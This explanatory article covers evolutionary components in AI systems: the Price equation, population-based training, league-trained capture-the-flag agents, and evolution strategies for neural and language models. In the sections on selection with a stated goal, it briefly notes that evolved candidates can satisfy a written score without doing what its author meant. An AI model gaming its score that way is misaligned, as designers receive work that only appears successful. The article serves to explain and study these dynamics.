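# Evolutionary search inside AI systems: how it selects, what it exploited, and what that says about unintended selection

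## What must be true for something inside an AI system to evolve?

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and makes altered copies of them, making more copies of the better candidates than of the worse ones. Some AI systems contain such a program. The candidates may be neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights), pieces of code, or players of a game. An explicit evolutionary component is a part of an AI system that designers deliberately built to work this way.

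Most of the examples come from four methods. In population-based training, many neural networks train in parallel, and a slightly altered copy of a strong one occasionally replaces a weak one. Evolution strategies make many copies of one network, add different random noise to each copy's weights, score the copies, and shift the original weights towards those that scored best. Genetic programming alters and recombines pieces of program code and keeps the programs that do well on tests. In league training, game-playing AIs learn by playing against a growing pool of rivals and saved past players, and the results determine later match-ups. These methods differ widely in how closely they resemble biological evolution, and judging the resemblance requires a definition of evolution that does not depend on biology.

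### Lewontin's conditions

Most people start from the definition that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness, roughly the rate of leaving descendants, is heritable, meaning that the contributions of parents and offspring to later generations correlate. Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three hold. In short, the selection conditions are variation, differences in reproduction linked to what varies, and heredity.

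Lewontin deliberately left genes off the list. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and thought that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to ecosystems. One of his examples is an experiment by Sol Spiegelman's group, who put RNA in a tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, and those that copied faster took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying, which gave it an advantage only when the chemical was present. With the chemical, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original strain. Without it, both doubled every minute. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) extends the list to languages, legal systems and car designs, though car designs have offspring in a much looser sense than RNA does.

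The unit of selection is the thing whose variants multiply at different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers of biology divide this idea into two roles. A replicator passes on copies of itself, while an interactor interacts as a whole with its environment, which makes the copying unequal. Genetic programming also separates these roles, since the computer copies a program's text but scores what the program does when it runs.

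The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thought Lewontin's wording both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because fitness itself need not be heritable. As Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out, if tall individuals have more offspring this year and height runs in families, average height rises, even if next year everyone has equally many. His own recipe concerns a single trait, Z, in a population with separate generations. Z will evolve by natural selection if:

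- Z varies;
- Z covaries with the number of offspring, partly because Z helps to cause the difference;
- the variation is heritable, and offspring inherit it without a bias in one direction.

The causal clause excludes luck and hitchhiking. If a winning program happens to contain a useless line of code, all its descendants will inherit the line, which may soon spread throughout the population without having been selected for. The clause about bias addresses an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth is strongly heritable (a figure of 0.74, where 1 would mean that differences between parents reappear in full among their children) and the rich have more children, but children tend to be poorer than their parents. These last two tendencies cancel exactly, so the population does not change.

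Even when a trait is highly heritable on average, selection may not change its average value. Godfrey-Smith imagines three short individuals and three tall ones. One tall individual has seven offspring, three of them short, and everyone else has one offspring of their own height. Tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and their offspring are taller on average, but the population's average height stays the same because the most fertile tall parent doesn't reliably pass on its height. Godfrey-Smith proposes weighting each parent's heritability by its number of offspring.

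### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a compact way to write all this down. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it, the change in a population's average trait value from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a candidate's trait value, z̄ is the average of z, and w is relative fitness, the number of offspring a candidate leaves divided by the average number. The first term, selection, is the covariance of fitness and trait value, which is positive when candidates with higher trait values tend to leave more offspring. The second term, transmission, is the average difference in trait value between offspring and parent, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

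The derivation starts with the new generation's average, which is the average of w(z + Δz). Because w averages 1, subtracting the old average leaves the two terms. If w is instead the raw number of copies, the selection term becomes Cov(w, z)/w̄, as in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012). Doubling every candidate's number of copies therefore doesn't change the strength of selection.

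In a simple example, four candidates have trait values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. A rule deletes the two lowest and makes two copies of each of the others. The average number of copies is one, so the relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Multiplying each candidate's fitness by its trait value and averaging the results gives (0 + 0 + 6 + 8)/4 = 3.5. Subtracting the product of average fitness and average trait value, 1 × 2.5, gives a covariance of 1. Heredity determines how much of that one point reaches the next generation.

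| Parent's value | Copies | Offspring, exact copying | Offspring, half the deviation kept | Average offspring, no heredity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| New average | | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

If copying is exact, Δz is zero, so the covariance is the whole change and the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5. *The Price Equation Program* singles out this case. If offspring keep only half of a parent's distance from 2.5, the transmission term is −0.5 and the average rises by only 0.5. Without heredity, the transmission term is −1, which cancels the gain even though the same parents were selected.

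Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. Godfrey-Smith raises a limitation that matters more here, which is that a covariance does not show what caused it. If the rule had picked two candidates by lottery and they had happened to be 3 and 4, the arithmetic would have been the same.

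### Why selection need not produce anything useful

Gardner also rewrites the selection term as the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness on the trait. If either is zero, selection stops. In the example, exact copying gives a second generation with values 3, 3, 4 and 4, and applying the rule again leaves only fours. The variance is then zero, and exact copying can never produce a five.

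Something has to keep producing new variants. In an evolutionary algorithm, variation operators do this. Mutation alters a single candidate, with random noise or, more recently, with a language model that rewrites code. Recombination, also called crossover, joins parts of two parents. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that most current AI lacks the heritable variation it would need to evolve. According to the paper, forms of selection among models are routine, but such variation does not arise by itself, and selection alone makes a population more uniform.

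Too much variation prevents adaptation, just as having none does. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) reworks Richard Dawkins's illustration of cumulative selection as a lock with 23 lettered wheels that must spell a given phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase, but leaving each correct letter in place once it turns up would reduce this to about ten minutes, even if the letters had to come right in a fixed order. If correct letters change again too easily, however, the search passes what Arthur calls the error threshold and becomes effectively random. Complex adaptations need gains to accumulate, but Lewontin's conditions can hold for a generation or two without any meaningful accumulation.

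Fitness measures only how well something gets copied, so a variant can be fit without being useful to the system that contains it. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that displaces the normal version inside the cell, although a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among moulds opposes it. An engineer who evolves programs is in a somewhat similar position, because whether selection serves her depends on how closely the conditions for being copied match what she wanted.

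### Selection with and without a stated goal

Engineers usually try to secure that match by defining a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines a fitness function as an automatic criterion for selection that reflects the researcher's goal. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. The computer then breeds from the controllers whose robots walked farthest. This is artificial selection, as when a horse breeder mates the fastest horses. The evaluator is the code, tests or simulator that computes the score.

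Engineers use "fitness" to mean a candidate's score, while biologists use it to mean how many descendants a candidate leaves, and the two can differ. In the worked example, suppose the trait value is the score. Candidates 3 and 4 have different scores but leave the same number of copies, because the copying rule depends only on whether a candidate is in the top half. The score affects evolution only through that rule, and anything else that changes how many copies a candidate leaves also contributes to its fitness in the biological sense, whether or not the designers thought of it.

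Other digital systems have no score or target set by the experimenters. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms, small self-copying programs that compete for processor time or for storage space for their code. Those that copy themselves before they disappear leave descendants. This is natural selection inside a computer, and researchers use it mostly to study evolution rather than to build things.

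The theory does not require scarcity, though scarcity is common in such systems. In Lewontin's counterexample, two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, and if one divides faster, its share still grows. In a related example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual splits into two offspring of its own type, one type after a day and the other after two days. Everyone has exactly two offspring, but the first type takes over because it doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. An algorithm that copies candidates as soon as their tests finish could favour quick-running candidates in this way, even if its score ignores speed.

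According to Godfrey-Smith, the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice drive many cases of natural selection too. The distinction matters somewhat in engineering, because a candidate can satisfy a written score without doing what the score's author meant. If nobody wrote a score, there is no stated goal to get wrong, but there is also no reason to expect the winners to be useful.

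### Why gradient descent is different

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which doesn't copy some variants more than others. The computer measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats these steps, often a great many times. Each update replaces the previous version of the network, so only one version exists at a time.

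One can force this into the Price equation by calling each step a generation. Each generation then has one parent with one offspring, so w is always 1 and the covariance is zero. The transmission term accounts for all of the improvement. The network gets better because each "offspring" differs from its parent in a helpful direction, not because one variant has out-reproduced another.

The mathematics of the two processes is nevertheless close. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that natural selection and gradient descent both fit the formula Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here θ is the list of traits or weights, f is the push towards better performance, M rescales that push, b collects other systematic changes such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In an evolving population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, which records how much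 variation selection can act on. As the traits cluster more tightly around their average, the regression of fitness on traits becomes an ordinary gradient. Frank says that the interpretation for natural selection rests on changing frequencies, while the one for gradient descent rests on the geometry around a single list of numbers. He does describe stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version that averages gradients over a batch of samples, as a quasi-population method. But it applies the average of many gradients to one set of weights, so there are no competing variants that leave different numbers of copies.

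Arthur's lock raises a different doubt, because there is only one lock and nothing reproduces, yet it still reaches a state that blind guessing would never find. Arthur argues that such a process should be called cumulative selection, with Lewontin's recipe as a special case, and he lists neural networks among his examples. That is a reasonable use of the word "selection", but it gives up the comparison between variants that Lewontin's conditions identify. *Natural Induction* points out that if we went further and treated all hill climbing as equivalent to evolution, a ball rolling down a hill would also count as adapting.

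A single network can contain a population. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* (Fernando, Vasas and colleagues, 2011) describes a network in which the competing units are routes that activity can take through it. The computer compares the rewards from two routes, then strengthens the winner's connections and weakens the loser's. In the paper's example, activity takes a route 25 per cent of the time before a win and 29 per cent after it. Routes also mutate by growing short detours that keep most of the original route. No separate object is copied, but a trait covaries with how often its route recurs, which is enough to meet Price's broad criterion. Ordinary gradient descent isn't designed to include such a contest; whether one could arise unplanned is a separate question.

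Selection among whole networks is easier to set up. If researchers train ten networks by gradient descent and delete the nine worst, they are doing what Godfrey-Smith calls culling. He doesn't count culling as evolution by natural selection because nothing reproduces. If they instead copy the survivor ten times, change each copy slightly, train all the copies again and repeat the process, Lewontin's conditions can hold, even though each network still learns by gradient descent between rounds of copying.

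## How does population-based training copy and select neural networks?

Population-based training copies and alters networks in much this way, but during training rather than between finished runs. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to deal with the difficulty of choosing hyperparameters. These are numbers that engineers have to set themselves, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network's weights. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin a run, and the best value often changes during training.

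Engineers had two main ways of finding good settings. They could train many networks side by side with different settings and keep the best one, but most of the computing then went to networks nobody would use. Or they could train networks one after another, using each result to choose the next settings, which is slow when a single run takes days or weeks. Population-based training starts like the first method, but during training the program overwrites weak networks with copies of strong ones.

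### One round with ten networks

Every network in the population goes through the same cycle:

1. It trains by gradient descent for a while with its own hyperparameters.
2. The program scores it, for example by its accuracy on examples held back from training.
3. If the score is poor compared with the others, the program replaces the network's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better network. The paper's name for this copy step is "exploit", which here has nothing to do with cheating a scoring rule.
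4. The program slightly changes the copied hyperparameters, and training resumes.

A common rule for the copy step, truncation selection, replaces each network in the bottom 20 per cent with a copy of a random network from the top 20 per cent. With ten networks, this rule overwrites two in each round. The standard change to a hyperparameter is to multiply it by 0.8 or 1.2. The scores and learning rates below are invented.

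| Network | Score | Learning rate | What happens | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 0.0010 | Keeps training | 0.0010 |
| B | 79 | 0.0020 | Keeps training | 0.0020 |
| C to H | 50 to 75 | Various | Keep training | Unchanged |
| I | 41 | 0.0100 | Copies B, then × 0.8 | 0.0016 |
| J | 35 | 0.0001 | Copies A, then × 1.2 | 0.0012 |

A and B now have two copies each, and I and J have none. Because the choice among the top two is random, A could also have replaced both I and J, leaving B with one copy.

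The Price equation separates the effects of selection and transmission. The copy step raises the average score by (82 + 79 − 41 − 35)/10 = 8.5 points. All of this gain comes from selection, because a learning rate affects only later updates, so the copies at first score the same as their parents. When training resumes, gradient descent changes all ten networks, and the resulting improvement counts as transmission. The average learning rate also falls by 0.00073. Selection accounts for 0.00071 of this drop, and the two random changes account for the rest.

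Real runs don't need rounds. Each network saves its weights and latest score to shared storage, and once it has trained long enough since its last change, it compares its score with those stored there at that moment. In the experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, this interval was between one million and ten million steps of play.

The copying rule can also vary. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, a 2026 mathematical paper, a network's chance of being copied is proportional to exp(F), where F is its score. A one-point lead multiplies that chance by about 2.7, so score differences affect selection even among the top networks.

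### Offspring inherit what their parents learned

The unit of selection here is a network together with its hyperparameters. Lewontin's conditions hold, but the heredity is unusual because a copied network starts with everything its parent has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his arm muscles. People associate the inheritance of acquired traits with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and Jaderberg and colleagues describe several earlier "Lamarckian" algorithms as related to the method.

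Gradient descent also supplies much of the variation. The random changes in step 4 affect only the hyperparameters. Two copies of the same network develop different weights because they then train at different learning rates and on different experience. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models the process as continuous training with occasional jumps, when one network copies another's weights.

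A toy problem in the 2017 paper shows why passing on partly trained weights is useful. Two numbers start at 0.9 and must be reduced to zero, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One worker can reduce only the first number and the other only the second, so each gets stuck at about 0.4 when working alone. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, the pair reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, which lets a worker reduce one number while keeping the progress already made on the other.

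In real networks, it is harder to tell which part of the copying matters, the weights or the hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues tried copying only the hyperparameters, only the weights, or both on four game levels, with a population of 20. Copying both beat independent training on all four levels. Copying only the weights beat it on two levels and did worse on the other two, and copying only the hyperparameters beat it on one.

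Population-based training copies weights and hyperparameters together, so a mediocre learning rate can spread if it is paired with good weights. Luck matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where one agent may stumble on a reward that the others miss. Copying that agent usefully spreads its discovery, but also spreads settings that may have had nothing to do with the discovery.

### What it achieved in 2017

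The original experiments covered games, translation and image generation. Their scores are now outdated, but they show how much the method improved the systems of the time.

| Task | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment | Per cent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | Per cent of human score | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | Per cent of human score | 36 | 39 |
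| English-to-German translation | BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Generating small images | Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The game experiments compared the population with the same number of networks trained independently from random settings. The translation baseline was harder to beat because engineers had already tuned it heavily, and the population improved on it only slightly. The population still found a learning-rate schedule much like the engineers' own, with an early jump followed by a gradual decline.

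Gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights, which BLEU does not provide. The copy step needs only a number to rank networks by, so in the translation experiment it could select for BLEU directly while gradient descent optimized a different measure.

### The capture-the-flag agents

That division of labour is central to the method's best-known success. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of Quake III Arena. *Science* published the work in 2019. Two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, on maps that change from game to game, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game, so a single win or loss gives very little information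 about which decisions were good, and a baseline agent that received only this final reward learned nothing.

The researchers therefore gave each of 30 agents its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other side score. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to collect these rewards, while selection among agents depended on winning. From time to time, the program took two agents from the population and estimated from past games which would win. The preprint gives the threshold for this estimate as 70 per cent. The losing agent then copied the better one's network, internal rewards and hyperparameters, and each inherited value had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by a fifth.

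The designers chose the outer goal and the list of events, and population-based training set the reward for each event. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. The agents' behaviour also changed, and following a teammate around became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.

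In a tournament with 40 human players, the agents won more often than the humans. A pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25 per cent of their games on changing maps. On one fixed map, though, they learned to win consistently after six hours by studying the agents' usual routes and avoiding them.

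The agents also reacted faster than humans, responding to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds compared with 559, and were more accurate, hitting with 80 per cent of their tags compared with 48. Lowering their accuracy to the human level reduced their win rate, but it remained higher than the humans'. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, report that in a further test, strong human players won 21 per cent of games against agents trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds. They also describe the population methods as part of the foundation of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player.

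Removing components gives some idea of what evolution contributed. One test had two agents fetch flags without opponents, a task on which they had not trained:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Trained against itself, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Trained in a population, with standard points | 14 |
| Trained in a population, with evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

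Replacing the standard points with evolved rewards raised the total from 14 to 23. The researchers' manual change to the network design added even more.

### Settings that help now and hurt later

Jaderberg and colleagues list greediness among the limitations of population-based training. The program compares networks by their current scores, and the settings that look best now may not lead to the best network.

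The clearest example is the learning rate, which population-based training tends to lower too early. A high rate makes a network take large steps and keep overshooting, which holds its score down but lets it explore. Lowering the rate lets the network settle, and its score rises almost at once. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training and lower it later. In a population, however, a network whose rate happens to fall early soon outscores the others and replaces them. If a later mutation raises the rate again, the score drops and the program overwrites that network before the higher rate can lead to a better score.

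Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained new networks from scratch with the schedules that populations of 50 had found. Those networks classified 71.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 76.6 per cent with a hand-tuned schedule.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, selects some networks for how fast they can improve. In the largest version, four groups of eight networks train alongside 18 evaluators. The first group runs ordinary population-based training. In each of the other groups, an evaluator takes a network's weights, trains them with the best settings from the next group down, and records how quickly the score rises. To make the comparison fair, the program compares networks over stretches where their learning curves pass through similar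 scores, and counts the one that improves faster as fitter, even if its present score is lower. When an evaluator's network clearly overtakes the one whose settings it borrowed, the evaluator's weights replace that network's. A successful lineage can therefore spend a long time at a high learning rate before moving down to a group with a lower one.

Schedules from this version reached 76.5 per cent, almost exactly matching the hand-tuned result. The version relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. It also takes a lot of computation, since each experiment trained 50 networks to recover roughly what engineers already knew.

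*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) shows that shorter runs can hide the problem. The paper compared population-based training with random search, which trains the same number of networks with random fixed settings and never copies any. On a simulated walking robot, population-based training was ahead after 50 million steps, with a score of 3,822 against 3,309. After a billion steps it had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. By then, population-based training trailed random search on four of the five tasks.

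Doulazmi and colleagues split the networks into four groups, which copied every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps. Slower groups could copy weights from faster ones but not hyperparameters, which kept prematurely low learning rates from spreading. With this method, the walking robot scored 9,545, and the method beat both alternatives on all five tasks.

### How one ancestor takes over

Repeated copying also makes the networks in a population more alike. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for their 2017 image-generation and Atari experiments, all the final networks in each tree descended from a single initial network. Their copying rule eventually leads to this result because the program never adds new founders, so a lineage that dies out is not replaced. Several lineages survived for a long time before only one remained.

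Population-based training works less well with small populations. On the Atari game Amidar, ten networks scored 1,511 with population-based training and 1,742 without it. With 80 networks, the scores were 3,018 with it and 2,055 without it. The 2017 paper recommends using at least 20 or so networks.

Loss of diversity is a separate problem from choosing short-sighted settings. Doulazmi and colleagues showed this by fixing all the hyperparameters and copying only weights, so that no learning rate could fall too early. On some tasks the population still did worse than networks trained independently, because frequent copying had concentrated it around one early solution. On other tasks, copying helped even with no settings to tune, so some of the method's reported gains come from spreading lucky runs.

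### Use on language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to further training of an already trained language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Eight copies of a small model trained in parallel, each on four graphics processors. Scores from small test batches are noisy, so the researchers made copying rarer than in the original method. Only models in the bottom quarter could be changed. A model moderately behind the leader kept its weights but got altered settings. A model far behind received a stronger model's weights and a random mixture of both models' settings, and was then mutated. The program compared models at equal amounts of computing time, so that none could rank higher just by running longer.

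The researchers ran two experiments on Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, one starting from well-tuned settings and the other from deliberately poor ones. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved near the end of training, both on average and by the model that did best on separate validation puzzles.

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best model | Poor start, average | Poor start, best model |
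|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Copying with mutation | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

With good settings, someone who needs only one model gains almost nothing from evolution, because the best independent run was about as good as the best evolved model. The benefit is large with poor settings, where the independent runs improved and then deteriorated, and copying alone prevented most of the damage. Mutation added about six more points, but some of that gain may not reflect better training, because mutation could also change how randomly a model sampled its answers during the test. Each population is a single evolutionary run whose eight members share ancestors, so its average is less reliable than an average of eight independent results.

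Xu and colleagues then tested whether the population had only found better settings. On a second benchmark, they combined the final settings of all eight models into one fixed set and trained eight new models with it. The new models did better than the original independent runs but worse than the evolved population. Good final settings therefore explain only part of the gain, and the rest comes from changing settings during training, inheriting trained weights, or both. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) found that its evolved schedules could train new networks with little compute and without a population. But it also suggests that it may sometimes be better to see such methods as ways to train weights than as ways to find hyperparameters.

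## Do evolution strategies select anything, or only estimate a gradient?

Unlike population-based training, which leaves most of the learning to gradient descent, evolution strategies never compute a network's gradient directly. The German engineers Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel published early versions in the 1970s. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI popularized a newer version with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*.

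### One update with four copies

The program keeps one network, the parent. In each round it makes n copies, adds different noise to each copy's weights, and lets every copy attempt the task. It then moves the parent according to the formula

θ_new = θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ F_i ε_i

Here θ is the parent's list of weights, and ε_i is the random noise for copy i, drawn from a bell curve. σ sets the size of the noise, so copy i has weights θ + σε_i. F_i is that copy's score, and α is the learning rate.

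Take an invented network with a single weight of 2.00, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.004.

| Copy | Noise | Weight | Score | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 2.10 | 8 | +8.0 |
| B | +0.5 | 2.05 | 7 | +3.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.95 | 5 | −2.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.90 | 4 | −4.0 |

The last column adds up to 5. Dividing by nσ, which is 0.4, gives 12.5, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a step of 0.05. The parent's weight becomes 2.05.

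In the older rule, the best few copies become the parents of the next generation, and the program combines them, for instance by averaging. Keeping A and B would give a weight of 2.075, and C and D would have no influence on it. In the newer rule, every copy affects the new weight. This is easier to see after subtracting the average score of 6 from each score, which leaves the total unchanged. C and D then have negative scores as well as negative noise, so they too push the weight upwards, and the parent moves away from bad copies as well as towards good ones.

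The method suits large computer clusters because the machines can regenerate each other's noise from shared random seeds, so they only need to exchange scores. With 1,440 processes running in parallel, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. They also trained on Atari games for one hour, and scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28 than the published results of a standard reinforcement learning method trained for a day. Their method used about as much computation as the standard one, but more game data.

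### Selection without lineages

The copies vary, and their scores depend on how they vary. The update is also closely related to the covariance term in the Price equation. When the noise averages zero, as it does here, the average of score times noise is the covariance between score and noise, which is 1.25 in the example. If the four copies had left exact copies of themselves in proportion to their scores, the next generation's average weight would have been 2.021. The evolution strategy moves the parent in the same direction, but the learning rate sets the distance.

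Heredity is the weakest part of the case for calling this selection. The program discards all four copies after the update and makes the next ones from the new parent, so nothing inherits A's weight of 2.10. Only the line of parents continues past one generation, so no variant's descendants can take over, as one network's descendants did in population-based training. The variation also doesn't run out, because the program adds fresh noise of the same size in every round.

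Godfrey-Smith's recipe refers to a candidate's number of offspring, and the copies in evolution strategies have none. One could instead count each copy's share in the next parent, but subtracting the average score makes the shares of C and D negative, and an organism can't have a negative number of offspring. Evolution strategies are therefore a borderline case. Differences in score change the average of the next generation, as they do under selection, but no individual network reproduces.

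The lack of lineages matters when changes work only in combination. Suppose one copy out of 30 scores well because two changes happen to work together. An algorithm with lineages can keep that copy intact and breed from it, whereas an evolution strategy adds only a small fraction of both changes to the parent, which may not help. Salimans and colleagues further reduced the influence of exceptional copies by replacing scores with ranks before each update.

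### A gradient, but of a blurred score

It is equally accurate to say that the method estimates a gradient. Subtracting the parent's score from every F_i doesn't change the update on average, because the noise averages zero. After the subtraction, the update depends on how much the score changes when the weights move a certain distance in a certain direction. Engineers call this a finite-difference estimate of the slope. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the random discrepancy between the two calculations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the population grows.

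The remaining question is which slope the method estimates. Traditional finite differences use tiny steps to find the slope at one point. In an evolution strategy the steps can be large, and the update follows the slope of

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) over all possible noise

Evolution strategies optimise the average score of many randomly altered copies of the parent. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that this makes the method favour networks whose weights can change without much loss of performance.

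A one-dimensional example shows how strong the preference can be. The score is 10 on a narrow peak that extends 0.1 to either side of its centre, 6 on a distant plateau that extends 2 to either side, and zero everywhere else. With noise of standard deviation 1, a parent at the centre of the peak has only 8 per cent of its copies on the peak, so its copies average about 0.8. A parent in the middle of the plateau has 95 per cent of its copies on the plateau, so its copies average about 5.7. The plateau parent's average is therefore about seven times as high, although the best network is on the peak. Reducing the noise to 0.05 reverses the preference, because the average becomes 9.5 for the peak parent and 6 for the plateau parent.

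A higher average score elsewhere helps only if the search can reach it. If the plateau begins two units from the centre of the peak, the average rises all the way from the peak to the plateau, and the parent will tend to move there. If the plateau begins three units away, the average falls before it rises, and a parent that starts on the peak will tend to stay there.

For small noise and a smooth score, J(θ) is roughly F(θ) plus σ²/2 times the total curvature at θ. Curvature is negative at a peak and more negative at a sharper one, so blurring lowers sharp peaks more. If the curvature is the same everywhere, blurring changes the score by the same amount at every point, and the preference for broad peaks disappears.

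The preference also disappears if the noise is small enough, but how small depends on the size of the network. With d weights, a typical copy is about σ√d away from its parent, because many small changes add up. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly mild conditions the update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the amount of blurring that remains in a particular network.

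### Tests of tolerance

Lehman and colleagues first compared evolution strategies with ordinary gradient-following on landscapes with only two adjustable numbers. The results depended heavily on the size of the noise.

| Landscape | Large noise | Very small noise |
|---|---|---|
| A ring of high scores around a hole that scores zero | Settles in the middle of the hole | Stops at the edge of the hole |
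| A rising path that becomes narrower | Stops partway | Gets further along |
| A rising slope with small peaks along it | Passes over the small peaks | Gets stuck on the first |
| A rising slope interrupted by a gap that scores zero | Crosses the gap | Stops at the gap |

In the first result, the copies score well because most of them land on the ring, but the parent has the worst possible score, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as the final network. The last result is more encouraging because the evolution strategy crossed the gap but stayed back from a cliff with nothing on the other side, since none of its copies had found anything there. Gradient-following with momentum, which carries it through flat areas, also crossed the gap, but it ran off the cliff.

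The researchers then trained a simulated humanoid, controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights, using three methods: an evolution strategy with noise of 0.02; a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5 per cent of a population of 12,501 and made altered copies of them; and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. They took ten independently trained networks from each method, all scoring around 6,000, and made 1,000 noisy versions of each network. They measured robustness as the median score of the noisy versions divided by the score of the original.

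Networks from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than those from the genetic algorithm or TRPO. The genetic algorithm also adds random noise to weights, but its networks were less robust even under the noise used in their own training, which was much smaller (0.00224) because larger noise had destabilized training. Random mutation alone therefore doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise. Other features of training matter too, since the TRPO networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's despite being trained without such noise.

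The score measured only walking, not tolerance. The researchers took the noise level from the 2017 OpenAI work, where Salimans and colleagues had chosen it for performance. The algorithm favored tolerance because of the way it turns scores into the next parent.

### Return for language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies to every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For several years few researchers had tried the method on large networks, because random search over billions of weights seemed hopeless. The study used only 30 noisy copies per round, while earlier work had often used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. To save memory, the program added noise to one layer at a time, then regenerated the noise from its seed after the test and subtracted it.

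The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers compared the method with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. GRPO has a model produce several answers to a question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5 per cent.

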